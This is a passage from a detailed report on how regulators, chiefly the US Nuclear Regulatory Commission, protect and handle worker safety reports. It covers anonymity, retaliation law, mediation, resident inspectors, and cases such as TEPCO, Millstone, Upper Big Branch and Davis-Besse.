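The technician could also have refused to give a name. The NRC accepts anonymous reports, but its staff are supposed to ask for contact details and explain why these are useful. If a caller still refuses, staff record any name or number shown on caller ID, tell the caller they have done so, and ask whether the agency may use it in the rare case that safety requires it. A worker who wants to be anonymous to the NRC itself should therefore not call from their own phone.

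The main drawback of reporting anonymously is that the worker can't answer follow-up questions. In 2024 someone reported anonymously that workers at Quad Cities, a nuclear plant in Illinois, were afraid to raise concerns. It was the only such report about the plant that year, and the NRC could not evaluate it because it was too vague. A short conversation about which department and manager the person meant might have given inspectors somewhere to start.

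According to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, a guide by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, the NRC likes to be sure it has understood a report before it sends inspectors, and sometimes goes back to the source during its inquiries. Knowing who made the report also helps the agency judge its credibility. An official can give a report about a pump more weight if they know the caller services it every week than if the caller might be repeating a rumour.

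An anonymous worker does not receive a closure letter and so has no easy way to challenge the result. As a partial remedy, the worker can call the coordinator later and prove that they made the report, for example with a code phrase agreed during the first call. This arrangement costs the regulator almost nothing, and any agency that takes anonymous reports could adopt it.

Most people who contact the NRC give their names and accept its ordinary protection, so their reports are confidential. The agency's practice is not to confirm or deny to the licensee that a particular person has made an allegation. Staff share the name only with colleagues who need it. The Union of Concerned Scientists says inspectors work without the name, but the NRC lets managers give it to the staff assigned to a case if they cannot evaluate the concern without it. Inspectors also write up their findings without mentioning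 that a worker prompted the visit.

Removing a worker's name from a report is often not enough to hide who made it. If only three people were on shift when the supervisor signed for the missing test, an inspector who asks for just that record lets the employer narrow the source to those three. Workers are easier to identify at small firms, so the NRC does not publish allegation counts for most materials licensees. Before releasing documents under freedom of information law, it normally also removes what it calls "fingerprinting" details, which could reveal who wrote a report.

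An inspector can make the source less obvious by asking for a month of test records from several pumps and finding the false record among them. The technician can help by telling the NRC who else knew about the test, since investigators cannot easily guess which details only one person could have supplied.

For workers who will not talk on these terms, the NRC offers *confidential source status*, a written agreement to protect their identity. It normally grants this status only when it cannot get the information another way, and it never does so for complaints of retaliation. An official can grant the status by telephone, and the two sides usually sign the agreement within two weeks. Staff may then send letters in plain envelopes with no government return address and drive rental cars to meetings. The NRC may consider subpoenaing a worker who turns down the offer and still withholds important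 information, if it knows how to reach them.

| | Anonymous report | Ordinary confidential report | Report from a confidential source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the NRC knows | At most a name or number from caller ID | Name and contact details | Name and contact details, usually with a signed agreement |
| How the worker learns the result | By calling the coordinator | By letter | By letter, possibly in a plain envelope |
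| Who can approve naming the worker to the licensee in a safety emergency if the worker objects | The NRC may have no name to give | The head of the responsible NRC office or region | The commissioners who head the agency |

### When the NRC may reveal a name

The NRC has to tell workers that its protection has limits, during the first conversation if possible. Under the NRC directive, it may have to identify someone who made a report:

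- to deal with an overriding safety issue;
- to pursue an investigation of wrongdoing;
- to support a hearing on a penalty or other enforcement action;
- to comply with an order from a court or an NRC tribunal, or to inform Congress or another government agency;
- to comply with freedom of information law;
- if the worker has acted in a way that defeats the purpose of protecting them, for example by naming themselves at a press conference.

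The NRC may also name a worker who has clearly said they don't mind, though it normally does so only if it needs to. When it investigates a complaint of retaliation, it always identifies the worker to the employer, because it cannot ask why a company dismissed someone without saying whom. The NRC (2023) tells workers that it normally does not investigate such a complaint if they want to stay confidential.

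In most other cases, staff need approval from the head of the responsible office before they reveal a name against a worker's wishes, and they have to notify the worker in writing. In a wrongdoing case, however, the Office of Investigations can disclose an identity at its own discretion, and someone from the NRC should then make a reasonable effort to explain the decision to the worker. The technician therefore takes a greater risk by reporting the false test record than by reporting the vibrating pump, even though both came up in the same call.

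Confidential sources have stronger protection. If the NRC wants to name one to a licensee during a safety emergency and the source objects or cannot be reached, the commissioners themselves must decide. A court can still order disclosure, in which case the NRC will try to limit who sees the name. The NRC can also share a source's identity with the Department of Justice, without telling the source, when the two agencies are pursuing the same matter.

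The list of exceptions is long, and a nervous worker who hears all of it at the start of a call may well hang up. But leaving it out is worse, because a worker who believes the promise is absolute cannot weigh the risk, and will warn colleagues against the channel if the NRC later has to break that promise.

### The disclosure at Tokyo Electric Power

In one Japanese case, the regulator failed to protect the name of the person who made a report and left the company to investigate itself. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, a former inspector for the American contractor General Electric, wrote to the Japanese government about a 1989 inspection at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). He said he had found cracks in a steam dryer, which removes moisture from steam on its way to the turbine, and that his team had edited them out of the inspection video at TEPCO's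 request.

Japan had just introduced legal protection for nuclear workers who reported violations, but according to press accounts, the regulator gave Sugaoka's name to TEPCO and told the company to check its own reactors. TEPCO kept running its reactors for two years while the inquiry continued.

The regulator made the affair public in August 2002. TEPCO admitted falsifying inspection records at its nuclear stations, and its president and several other senior figures resigned. By April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

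An NRC review board following the current directive would probably not have sent such a report to the licensee, because Sugaoka was accusing it of deceiving its regulator. Passing on his name also did harm that a right to reinstatement could not have repaired. He no longer worked for General Electric, but an inspector who moves from plant to plant depends on plant owners to let him in.

In December 2002, Japan's legislature amended its nuclear and electricity laws to make operators' regular self-inspections a legal requirement and to raise the penalties for falsifying the results. Doubts about self-inspection remained. Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, told Nilsen that the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima followed years of collusion between the government and the plant's owner, including "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems.

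A separate law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 2004, protects workers who report. In force since April 2006, it bars employers in every industry from dismissing workers for reports that meet its conditions, and it also covers contractors' employees. The original Act set no penalty for leaking a worker's name. An amendment that took effect in June 2022 made such a leak a criminal offence for people an organisation appoints to handle reports from its own workforce.

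## Preventing and answering retaliation

When a company dismisses someone for reporting a danger, the worker loses a wage and colleagues see that reporting can lead to dismissal. An agency or court can order the company to return the job and the lost pay, but that may do little to reassure colleagues, who may remember the worker's year of uncertainty better than the eventual payment. Workers can also stop reporting faults without anyone being dismissed, if managers make it unpleasant enough to speak up.

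In the American nuclear industry, the Department of Labor handles a worker's claim for compensation after retaliation, and the NRC acts against the employer. OSHA, which is part of the department, investigates the claim under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The NRC's rule for reactors, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids the same retaliation, and the NRC can enforce it with notices of violation, fines and orders. It cannot award back pay or reinstate the worker, so a dismissed worker who complains only to the NRC may see the company fined and receive nothing.

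Section 211, reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, protects workers who tell their employer about a suspected violation of nuclear law, refuse to take part in one after pointing it out, or help with official proceedings. It also covers employees of contractors and subcontractors. It does not protect a worker who deliberately caused a violation without the employer's direction.

The Act also separates the safety question from the employment dispute. The NRC must not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. It must also ignore a Department of Labor finding of no retaliation when deciding whether the hazard exists, since a technician whom the company had good reason to dismiss may still have been right about the pump.

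### One dismissal under two laws

Most American workers outside the nuclear industry who report a workplace hazard rely on section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which is much weaker. Suppose an electrician reports a faulty circuit breaker in January 2026 and is fired on 4 February. His supervisor had complained about the report in an email, but the company says it fired him for repeated lateness.

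If he worked at a nuclear plant and the breaker supplied safety equipment, he has 180 days to complain, until 3 August. If he worked at a furniture factory, he has 30 days, until 6 March. An electrician who spends February looking for work and first sees a lawyer in late March can still complain under the nuclear law, but is too late under the general law unless OSHA finds grounds to extend the deadline. Nuclear workers once had only 30 days as well, according to the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*. Some states run their own OSHA-approved programmes, and a worker there can also complain to the state within the limit its law sets, according to an OSHA fact sheet.

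Now suppose he files on 2 March, in time under both laws. As a nuclear worker, he has to show that his report was a *contributing factor* in the dismissal. The supervisor's email might be enough. The company then wins only if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, perhaps by showing that it had dismissed other people for the same number of late arrivals.

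As a factory worker, the electrician has to show *but-for causation*, meaning that he would still have his job if he had not made the report. OSHA (2021) removed older wording from its rules to make clear that this is the only test. The report need not be the company's sole reason for firing him, but it is now mainly up to him to show that the company would not have fired him for the late arrivals alone.

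If the nuclear electrician has no final decision by 2 March 2027, and he has not delayed it in bad faith, he can take the case to a federal court, which will consider it afresh. The factory electrician cannot sue under section 11(c). A federal appeals court held in 2017 that the decision to sue belongs to the Department of Labor, according to Paley Rothman's *D.C. Circuit Confirms That Employees Cannot Sue for OSHA Retaliation*. If OSHA dismisses his complaint, he has 15 days to ask OSHA to review the dismissal.

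The table shows the main differences. Its section 11(c) column is based on OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* (2019) and the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), read together with the later rule on causation.

| | Section 211, nuclear | Section 11(c), general workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to complain | 180 days | 30 days |
| What the worker must show | The report contributed to the employer's action | The employer would not have acted without the report |
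| Who can go to court | The worker, after a year without a final decision | Only the Department of Labor |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages and legal costs | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory and punitive damages |
| Return to work before the final decision | Yes, if the worker wins the hearing | No |

Section 11(c) allows punitive damages more broadly than section 211, under which a court can award them when the government sues an employer for disobeying an order.

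Which law applies depends on what the worker reported as well as where he works. Section 211 covers nuclear safety, so an electrician at a nuclear plant who complains about a missing handrail probably has to rely on section 11(c). Someone who has reported problems with both a handrail and a reactor component would be wise to treat 30 days as the deadline.

### How complaints to OSHA end

Section 211, the stronger law, which covers nuclear workers, has not produced visibly better results at OSHA than section 11(c). In fiscal years 2018 to 2023, OSHA reached 159 decisions under section 211 and 12,957 under section 11(c). It upheld about 1 per cent of complaints under each law (two cases under section 211), and about 27 per cent under each ended in a settlement. OSHA dismissed 57 per cent of section 211 complaints and 54 per cent of section 11(c) complaints, and workers withdrew most of the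 rest.

The burden of proof may still make a difference. A nuclear worker with a stronger legal position may get more money in a settlement, and the tables do not include the amounts. A six-month deadline may also let in weaker complaints that a 30-day limit would have shut out. But few nuclear workers use their right to go to court. Only six of the 159 complaints moved from OSHA to federal court, perhaps because a lawsuit is expensive for someone without a salary.

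The tables also leave out complaints that OSHA never accepted for investigation. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, examined 1,744 retaliation complaints related to Covid-19 from the first months of the pandemic. OSHA had opened investigations into one in five and dismissed or closed 54 per cent without investigating.

Under section 211, the Department of Labor is supposed to finish its investigation within 30 days and issue an order within 90. Its whistleblower staff at OSHA fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. OSHA accepted 3,352 complaints in 2025, or about 29 for each member of that staff.

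The office that handles nuclear complaints may also change. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, OSHA proposed moving 38 of those employees to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Department of Labor, which would take over every retaliation law except section 11(c). The labor secretary can make the transfer without new legislation, according to lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns*. At the end of July 2026, DeMarco (2026) still described OSHA as enforcing all 25 laws. OSHA received only 13 nuclear complaints in fiscal 2023, so a smaller office might have nobody who has handled one, though it might also give them more attention.

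### The NRC's four-part test

A worker who complains to the NRC about retaliation first has to make what lawyers call a *prima facie showing*, which means giving facts that would reasonably suggest retaliation if they were true. The facts must indicate four things:

- The worker did something the law protects, such as reporting a safety concern.
- The employer took an adverse action against the worker, such as dismissal or demotion.
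- The people responsible for that action knew about the report.
- The report was at least part of the reason for the action.

The third part can be hard to prove for someone who reported confidentially. If the NRC has kept the worker's name secret and a manager has merely guessed it, the worker may have no evidence that the manager knew. Raising the concern internally in writing as well creates that evidence, but it also lets the manager work out who went to the NRC.

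In 2024, 41 per cent of the discrimination concerns about reactors met the test, up from 39 per cent the year before, according to the NRC's trends report. The rest probably include ordinary disputes about pay or promotion, and some real retaliation that the worker could not connect to a safety report.

By 30 April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination concerns that workers raised in 2024. An investigation can take a year, and the NRC had closed only 26 per cent of the concerns that warranted one. In 83 per cent of those closed cases, the worker had withdrawn after the agency offered mediation or an investigation.

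The 83 per cent could represent as few as five withdrawals out of six closed cases. It also doesn't show why the workers withdrew. One may have found a better job, while another may have feared that an investigation would end any chance of working in the industry again. The NRC could learn more by asking each of them than from the percentage. The 2024 figures are not enough to judge how common retaliation is or whether the agency responds well to it.

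In fiscal 2025, the NRC's investigators opened 23 discrimination investigations, up from 11 in fiscal 2021, and closed 25, according to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. They opened about 40 a year before the pandemic, according to *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), an article by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents nuclear companies. The firm also points out that the NRC report, unlike earlier editions, omits how many investigations substantiated wrongdoing. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any of the 25 closed cases ended in the worker's favor.

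The NRC proposed no fine against any reactor licensee in 2025, for retaliation or any other violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). The agency regards a high share of violation notices without fines as a good sign, because it suggests that companies find and correct most violations themselves. This reasoning fits accidental violations, such as a mislabelled container, better than retaliation, because a company that retaliates has usually decided to do so and is unlikely to report itself.

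### Mediation before an investigation

If a complaint passes the four-part test, the NRC can offer the worker and the employer talks with a neutral mediator before it investigates. Either side can leave at any time, and the worker can still ask for an investigation if the talks fail. If the two sides settle, the NRC does not investigate the alleged retaliation or penalise the company for it. The agency treats a settlement reached through the company's own mediation the same way.

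The NRC made 18 such offers in 2024, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. By mid-April 2025, one case mediated in 2024 had settled and two were still open. The settled case began with an allegation made before 2024. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled.

Mediation can give a worker things that an NRC investigation cannot, such as money, a transfer or an agreed reference. The NRC also argues that a quick settlement limits the damage a long dispute does to the rest of the workplace. This is plausible when a dismissal came from a misunderstanding between two people. But when a manager habitually punishes people who report faults, a private settlement compensates one of them and leaves the manager in place. Colleagues may hear only that someone complained and then left.

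A settlement may not bar a worker from talking to the regulator, because NRC rules forbid terms that would restrict or discourage protected activity (the text of one such rule is on FindLaw, a legal reference website). The NRC could also count settlements by site and department. For example, three settlements in two years involving the same maintenance manager would justify a visit, even if no case reached an investigator.

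The NRC also uses mediation after an investigation, when it is considering a penalty. This mediation is between the agency and the company, and it can lead to a *confirmatory order*, which makes the company's promises legally binding. Those promises can include changes that affect the whole workforce, so this kind of mediation is better suited to fixing problems across a workplace.

### Letters to the company

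When the NRC concludes that workers at a site are afraid to raise concerns and that the company needs to act, it typically sends the company a *chilling effect letter*, as it did to TVA in 2016 about Watts Bar. The letter is meant to make sure that the company is taking steps to fix this. It carries no fine, so the pressure comes from inspectors returning to see what the company has done.

The NRC can send a second kind of letter after the Department of Labor or a court finds that a nuclear employer retaliated, asking what the company has done about the effect on other workers. If people at the plant already know about the finding, for example from the press, the NRC can make the letter public to show them it is paying attention. The NRC sent no letters of either kind in 2024.

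### Saint Lucie, 2024

The NRC did find a chilled workplace that year, at Florida Power & Light's Saint Lucie plant. The agency received 20 allegations from people at the site in 2024, up from four in 2023. The median for American plants was three. Ten of the concerns were about a chilled environment, and most came from the operations department, whose staff run the reactors.

In June 2024, NRC inspectors finished a general inspection that included interviews with 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. They concluded that staff felt free to raise concerns, although most of the 12 were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the employee concerns programme. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment, and that most operators would not raise nuclear safety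 concerns through their chain of command. If the NRC had relied on the 12 interviews, it would have missed the problem in operations, where failing to raise concerns was most dangerous.

Saint Lucie employees also made six complaints of discrimination in 2024, half of them involving operations. The NRC closed all six without substantiating any, and a third of the workers who made them chose not to continue with their complaints. The plant does not appear in the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, which counts, for each site, the complaints from January 2022 to June 2026 that passed the four-part test. The company told the NRC that it had not seen any discrimination concerns itself. A regulator that looked only for provable retaliation would have found nothing wrong at Saint Lucie, even though most of the plant's operators would not tell their managers about a safety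 problem.

Inspectors returned in December 2024 to review the company's corrective actions. In March 2025 they spoke to 29 people, mostly from operations, and studied two independent assessments of the plant's safety culture. They found no new problems. This is encouraging, but it does not show that operators had begun to trust their managers. Asking the original 75 people the same question again would have been a better test.

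### The repair of Millstone

The NRC had gone much further in the 1990s at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how crews at Unit 1 routinely moved used fuel into a storage pool sooner than the licence allowed, and moved more at once than the pool's cooling system was designed to handle. All three reactors shut down in early 1996 so the owner could deal with this and many other safety problems.

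The owner, an independent contractor and NRC inspectors all investigated and found that the problems had built up because workers feared retaliation for reporting them. The NRC fined the owner for individual acts of retaliation. In October 1996 it also ordered the owner to hire an independent firm to oversee how it handled employees' concerns, so workers who distrusted the plant's managers would have an outsider checking what they did.

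In surveys in 1997, 39 per cent of workers said they knew colleagues who had suffered for raising concerns, and 11 per cent said they knew colleagues who would not take a concern to the employee concerns programme. Unit 3 stayed shut for more than two years and Unit 2 for more than three. Unit 1 never reopened. The NRC fined the company $2.1 million for the safety problems, a record at the time, but the repairs and lost income cost far more and nearly bankrupted the company.

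Lochbaum, who is generally critical of the NRC, judges that its interventions at Millstone and several other plants worked and lasted. His evidence is that later safety problems at those plants came from causes such as poor maintenance and faulty equipment, with no sign of a poor safety culture. He doesn't cite a later survey that repeated the 1997 questions, which would be more direct evidence. It is hard to separate the effect of the independent overseer from that of the shutdown. Managers who cannot sell electricity until the regulator is satisfied have a strong reason to listen to their staff, so a regulator that could only recommend an overseer should not expect the same result.

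Some of the measures at other plants are cheaper and aim to stop retaliation before it happens. In 2004 the owner of Salem and Hope Creek, neighbouring plants in New Jersey, set up a board of executives to review proposed disciplinary actions, promotions and transfers. In the electrician's case, such a board could have asked whether colleagues with the same number of late arrivals had kept their jobs. This is easy to ask before a dismissal, but getting an answer afterwards may take a lawsuit. However, the executives may side with the manager, particularly if they also dislike the worker's report.

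After a supervisor at the South Texas Project nuclear plant retaliated against four workers, the NRC ordered the plant's owner in 1998 to consider employees' views in supervisors' annual appraisals and to assess the plant's safety culture periodically. The appraisals gave supervisors a personal reason to handle complaints well, though they may also have tempted some to seek popularity.

### Fear inside the regulator

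A channel to the regulator also depends on whether the regulator's own staff feel able to speak up. An inspector who expects trouble for contradicting a manager may hesitate to press a plant worker's concern. Lochbaum reports that NRC managers knowingly tolerated Millstone's refuelling practices until the agency's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, identified the violations.

He also collected the results of surveys of NRC employees. The share who said they could not disclose a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal rose from 8 per cent in 2010 to 13 per cent in 2015. In a 2013 survey, 53 per cent said their colleagues would not use the *non-concurrence process*, which lets staff refuse to sign a document they disagree with. Of the employees who had used it, 75 per cent felt their performance appraisals had suffered, 63 per cent reported being excluded from work activities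 and 25 per cent reported verbal abuse by managers.

Lochbaum argues that these figures are comparable to those at plants where the NRC intervened. At Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where corrosion had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid, 7 per cent of workers said in 2003 that they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation. This is a fair challenge to the agency, but the surveys asked different questions of different workforces. The figures for the whole staff are harder to dismiss than those for people who had used the non-concurrence process, which may rest on very few answers, since all three percentages would fit a group of eight.

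About three-quarters of the NRC's senior and middle managers had a favourable view of its procedures for handling disagreement, compared with fewer than half of other staff. A similar gap at a power plant would worry an inspector, because the managers who could fix the procedures would be less likely than other staff to think they need fixing.

These surveys are about a decade old and do not describe the agency's present workforce. In June 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American think tank, brought together former NRC commissioners, senior leaders and staff to discuss the agency's internal culture (Lutz and Cole, 2025, *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*). But a discussion among invited participants cannot show whether the share of employees who fear reprisal has risen or fallen since 2015.

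NRC employees do have legal protection, because section 211 names the agency as an employer that must not retaliate. Federal law also requires agencies to include whistleblower protection in supervisors' performance standards and to tell Congress each year how many supervisors failed to meet them. The NRC (2026) sent its latest report in June. The count includes only supervisors whom senior officials were willing to mark down, so a low number could reflect either good supervisors or lenient reviews.

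## Stationing inspectors at the site

Plant workers are more likely to meet resident inspectors than any other NRC employees. About 150 resident inspectors work at nuclear power plants, fuel factories and reactor construction sites, according to the NRC, and workers can approach them in person. Congress had doubts about the idea from the start. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) quotes a House committee that expected frequent contact with a plant's operator to weaken an inspector's objectivity and questioned whether one person could know enough to oversee a whole plant. Most of the rules about resident inspectors are meant to address one of these two objections.

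### From four sites to every plant

Until the mid-1970s, inspectors travelled to plants from five regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In June 1974 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial in which two inspectors based at or near the plants covered four sites between them. By late 1976 the inspectors were spending more time on site and knew the plants better. The NRC found no clear evidence that they had lost their objectivity, but the trial was too small and too short, at two inspectors and a little over two years, to show much either way.

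The agency then compared four arrangements. It could keep an inspector near each cluster of plants, put at least one full-time inspector at every site, inspect around the clock, or add a permanent watch in the control room. It chose a full-time inspector at every site, which would cost 30 per cent more than the existing programme and more than double the time inspectors spent there. The round-the-clock options would have cost much more without making inspectors correspondingly more useful. The NRC acknowledged that its choice carried the greatest risk to objectivity, because a lone inspector would deal with the same company every day.

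President Carter asked for resident inspectors in April 1977, and the NRC's commissioners approved them in June. The agency assigned the first 20 in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that July the commissioners raised the minimum to two residents at most sites. The plan for 1980 grew from 76 residents to 157. By 1981 every power reactor site had at least one, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Survey of NRC's Support Provided to Resident Inspectors* (2014). The total has changed little in recent years. The Inspector General counted about 148 residents at 67 facilities in October 2013.

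Filling the posts was harder than approving them. The first senior residents were drawn from the regional offices' most experienced inspectors, which left those offices short of people. Residents lost an average of $5,000 in unreimbursed moving costs, and one reported losing $14,000. The NRC now offers residents a special pay scale and incentives for relocation and retention, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. Even so, Aird (2026) reported in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent of their planned staffing in 2025. That was an improvement on previous years.

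### A day at the plant

On a typical day, a resident visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook and watches them run the plant. The resident then walks through parts of the site, observes a test or a repair, and checks the plant's fault-tracking system to see whether staff have recorded problems and fixed them. Residents also routinely ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They do some inspections at night or at weekends. In the programme's early years, most residents also telephoned a regional supervisor almost every working day.

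The main practical advantage of resident inspectors is that they can observe work directly instead of relying on records. The operators at Watts Bar did not record the rising water level in the logbook, but a resident who happened to be in the control room could have seen it. Before the programme, regional inspectors spent only about a fifth of their time on site watching work and the rest reading documents, so a neatly falsified record had a good chance of satisfying them.

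Between October 1978 and June 1979, resident inspectors spent about 95 per cent of their working time on site but only 53 per cent inspecting, about twice the share for regional inspectors. Writing up results took another 16 per cent, and requests from other NRC offices took much of the rest. Some residents spent more than 15 per cent of their time collecting the post, because the NRC sent it to the nearest post office, often 15 to 25 miles away. In 2013, residents still complained about clerical work, telling the Inspector General that their office assistants worked too few hours to take on more of it.

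Suppose a mechanic stops a resident inspector in a corridor and says his supervisor has told the crew to skip a step in a valve test. The remark goes through the same process as a call to the hotline. But the resident probably knows the valve and the supervisor, and can ask at once which step the crew skipped and on which shift. A hotline operator might not think to ask, and the mechanic might not be available later.

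The resident can also follow up less conspicuously. If an inspector drives in from the regional office and asks for the records of one valve, the supervisor will wonder who called. A resident looks at valves every week, so once the NRC has decided how to handle the report, the resident can include that valve in the next round of checks.

Anyone walking down the corridor can see the mechanic talking to the resident, so the resident can suggest moving to the NRC's office or speaking by telephone that evening. The mechanic is probably better protected if the resident chats with a dozen workers on every round, because then nobody learns much from seeing one more conversation. A resident who normally talks only to managers draws attention to any mechanic who stops to speak.

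A worker who approaches a resident inspector also gives up anonymity, because the inspector sees the worker's face and may well know the worker's name. Workers can therefore report to the inspector confidentially, but a worker who wants to stay anonymous to the NRC has to report by phone or mail.

### The powers that come with the post

The NRC's rules give residents four powers that matter for hearing from workers. The most basic is free movement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 10.50.70 Inspections* requires the licensee to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the site's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. The NRC added the comparison with employees after people commented on its draft. This standard is useful because a company cannot easily delay inspectors without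 also delaying its own staff. Residents can also move around the site unescorted, so workers can talk to them without a manager listening.

The licensee must also provide an office on the site, free of charge. The office must be private, so that no one outside can see or hear what happens inside, which matters to a worker who comes in with a complaint. The NRC supplies the furniture and the communications equipment, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). This also protects workers, because a company that ran the inspector's telephone line could find out who had called.

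A separate rule, 10 CFR 19.15, lets inspectors consult workers privately about radiation protection and other matters under the NRC's rules, as far as the inspectors think an effective inspection requires. During an inspection, any worker may also privately tell an inspector about a past or present condition that the worker believes has contributed to a violation. The company therefore cannot insist that a manager or company lawyer sit in when a worker wants to speak to an inspector alone.

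Finally, the licensee of a power reactor must make sure that its employees and contractors do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the site, unless the inspector asks them to. The word "presence" is important for resident inspectors because people already know they are at the site, but a call from the control room saying that the resident is on the way down would help a crew with something to hide. The rule for fuel factories, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 10.70.55 Inspections*, gives residents the same access as at a reactor but does not ban announcing them.

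### Radio warnings at Upper Big Branch

The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. Their families said crews had been warned of inspections, and later investigations and trials confirmed this. Security guards announced inspectors' arrival over the radio, and mine staff passed the warning to the crews underground, even though mining law forbids anyone to give advance notice of an inspection.

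Advance warning of an inspection is especially useful in a mine because the inspector may take an hour to reach the coal face. In that time, a foreman can hang a missing ventilation curtain or spread crushed limestone over coal dust to make it less explosive. MSHA concluded that a small methane ignition had grown into a massive coal dust explosion, and that the company had failed to control the dust. This happened even though the agency's inspectors had visited the mine often and had issued hundreds of citations and orders in 2009.

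The mine's head of security, Hughie Elbert Stover, told investigators that company policy forbade such warnings, although he had instructed the guards to give them. A federal jury convicted him in 2011 of making false statements and obstructing the investigation, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. A former superintendent, Gary May, later pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included giving advance notice of inspections.

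Warnings also undermine workers' reports. If a miner calls MSHA about a missing curtain, but the guards announce the inspector and the curtain is in place by the time the inspector reaches it, the agency would probably record the complaint as unfounded. The miner would have risked reporting for nothing and might look unreliable the next time. A regulator that wants workers to report brief or easily hidden violations therefore has to ban warnings and enforce the ban.

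A resident inspector would have made the guards' radio call at the gate less useful, but crews could still have tracked the inspector's movements underground. The NRC's rule deals with this directly, and an agency posting resident inspectors elsewhere could copy its wording.

### Familiarity, expertise and defects that come to look normal

An inspector who works beside the same people for years may start to see problems as they do. In the programme's first years, supervisors listened for resident inspectors who said "my licensee" on the phone. The NRC also refused to send inspectors to a plant whose owner had recently employed them. It forbade them to share a car with plant employees, ride the company bus or attend company-sponsored events.

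These restrictions extend into private life. Greher and colleagues found that the rules also applied to resident inspectors' families, which sharply limited whom they could mix with in a small town where the utility was a major employer. The NRC discourages inspectors from socialising with plant employees and now requires them to tell their managers about any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. Workers may find it harder to trust an inspector who keeps this distance.

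The NRC originally limited a posting to between three and five years because it thought inspectors were more likely to lose their objectivity in longer assignments. The limit is now seven years. A longer posting gives workers more time to get to know the inspector, and fewer families have to move, but it also gives the inspector two more years to get used to the plant's way of doing things.

Having two residents is probably a better safeguard than any of the social rules, because each can question the other's judgement every day. Other agencies with resident inspectors consistently recommended having two to the NRC. But the second inspector is usually junior, and in 1980 many had just joined the agency, so they would have found it hard to tell a senior colleague that he had become too friendly with the plant manager.

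The effectiveness of these safeguards is hard to measure. In 1980 some NRC staff suspected that residents cited fewer violations than regional inspectors. Fewer citations could have meant that residents were lenient or that plants with residents complied better, and later statistical studies of inspectors have faced the same ambiguity. The NRC has a yearly measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which appears to track whether residents gain experience away from their own plants. It was rated red, the worst grade, for 2025. The agency attributes this to the government shutdown late that year and expects the rating to recover in 2026.

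No resident inspector is an expert in every field a plant involves, such as welding, electronics, chemistry and radiation protection. The NRC makes its residents generalists and sends specialists from the regional offices to support them. In the Inspector General's survey, only 51 per cent of residents agreed that they received timely, high-quality technical support in resolving regulatory questions. Of the 144 residents invited, 79 completed the survey, and frustrated residents may have been more likely to respond. One resident complained that headquarters sometimes suggested experts who knew little about the subject.

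The NRC has also sometimes sent inspectors to a type of plant they had not trained on. In *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, Lochbaum (2014) recalled teaching a course at the agency's training centre on boiling water reactors, one of the two main American designs. One student, a new graduate, did very well. The NRC then made him or her a resident inspector at a plant with the other design, the pressurised water reactor, even though a course on that design had been running at the same time.

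Familiarity and limited expertise can combine to make defects seem normal. A resident inspector who has walked past a puddle under a pump every morning for a year, and has heard a plausible explanation from an engineer, may no longer notice it, while a visitor will ask about it. This can happen even if the resident isn't friendly with the company, so rules about carpools don't prevent it.

### What the residents saw at Davis-Besse

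In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the pressure at that spot.

The residents could not see the lid while the reactor was running, because it was under insulation inside the containment building. But the leak left traces that they could see or read about. Boric acid coated the building's air coolers, which staff had to clean repeatedly. Rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of the radiation monitors. These filters had once lasted about a month, but by late 2001 staff were changing them every other day. During a shutdown in April 2000, staff photographed reddish deposits running down from the lid and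 put the photograph in the plant's fault-tracking system.

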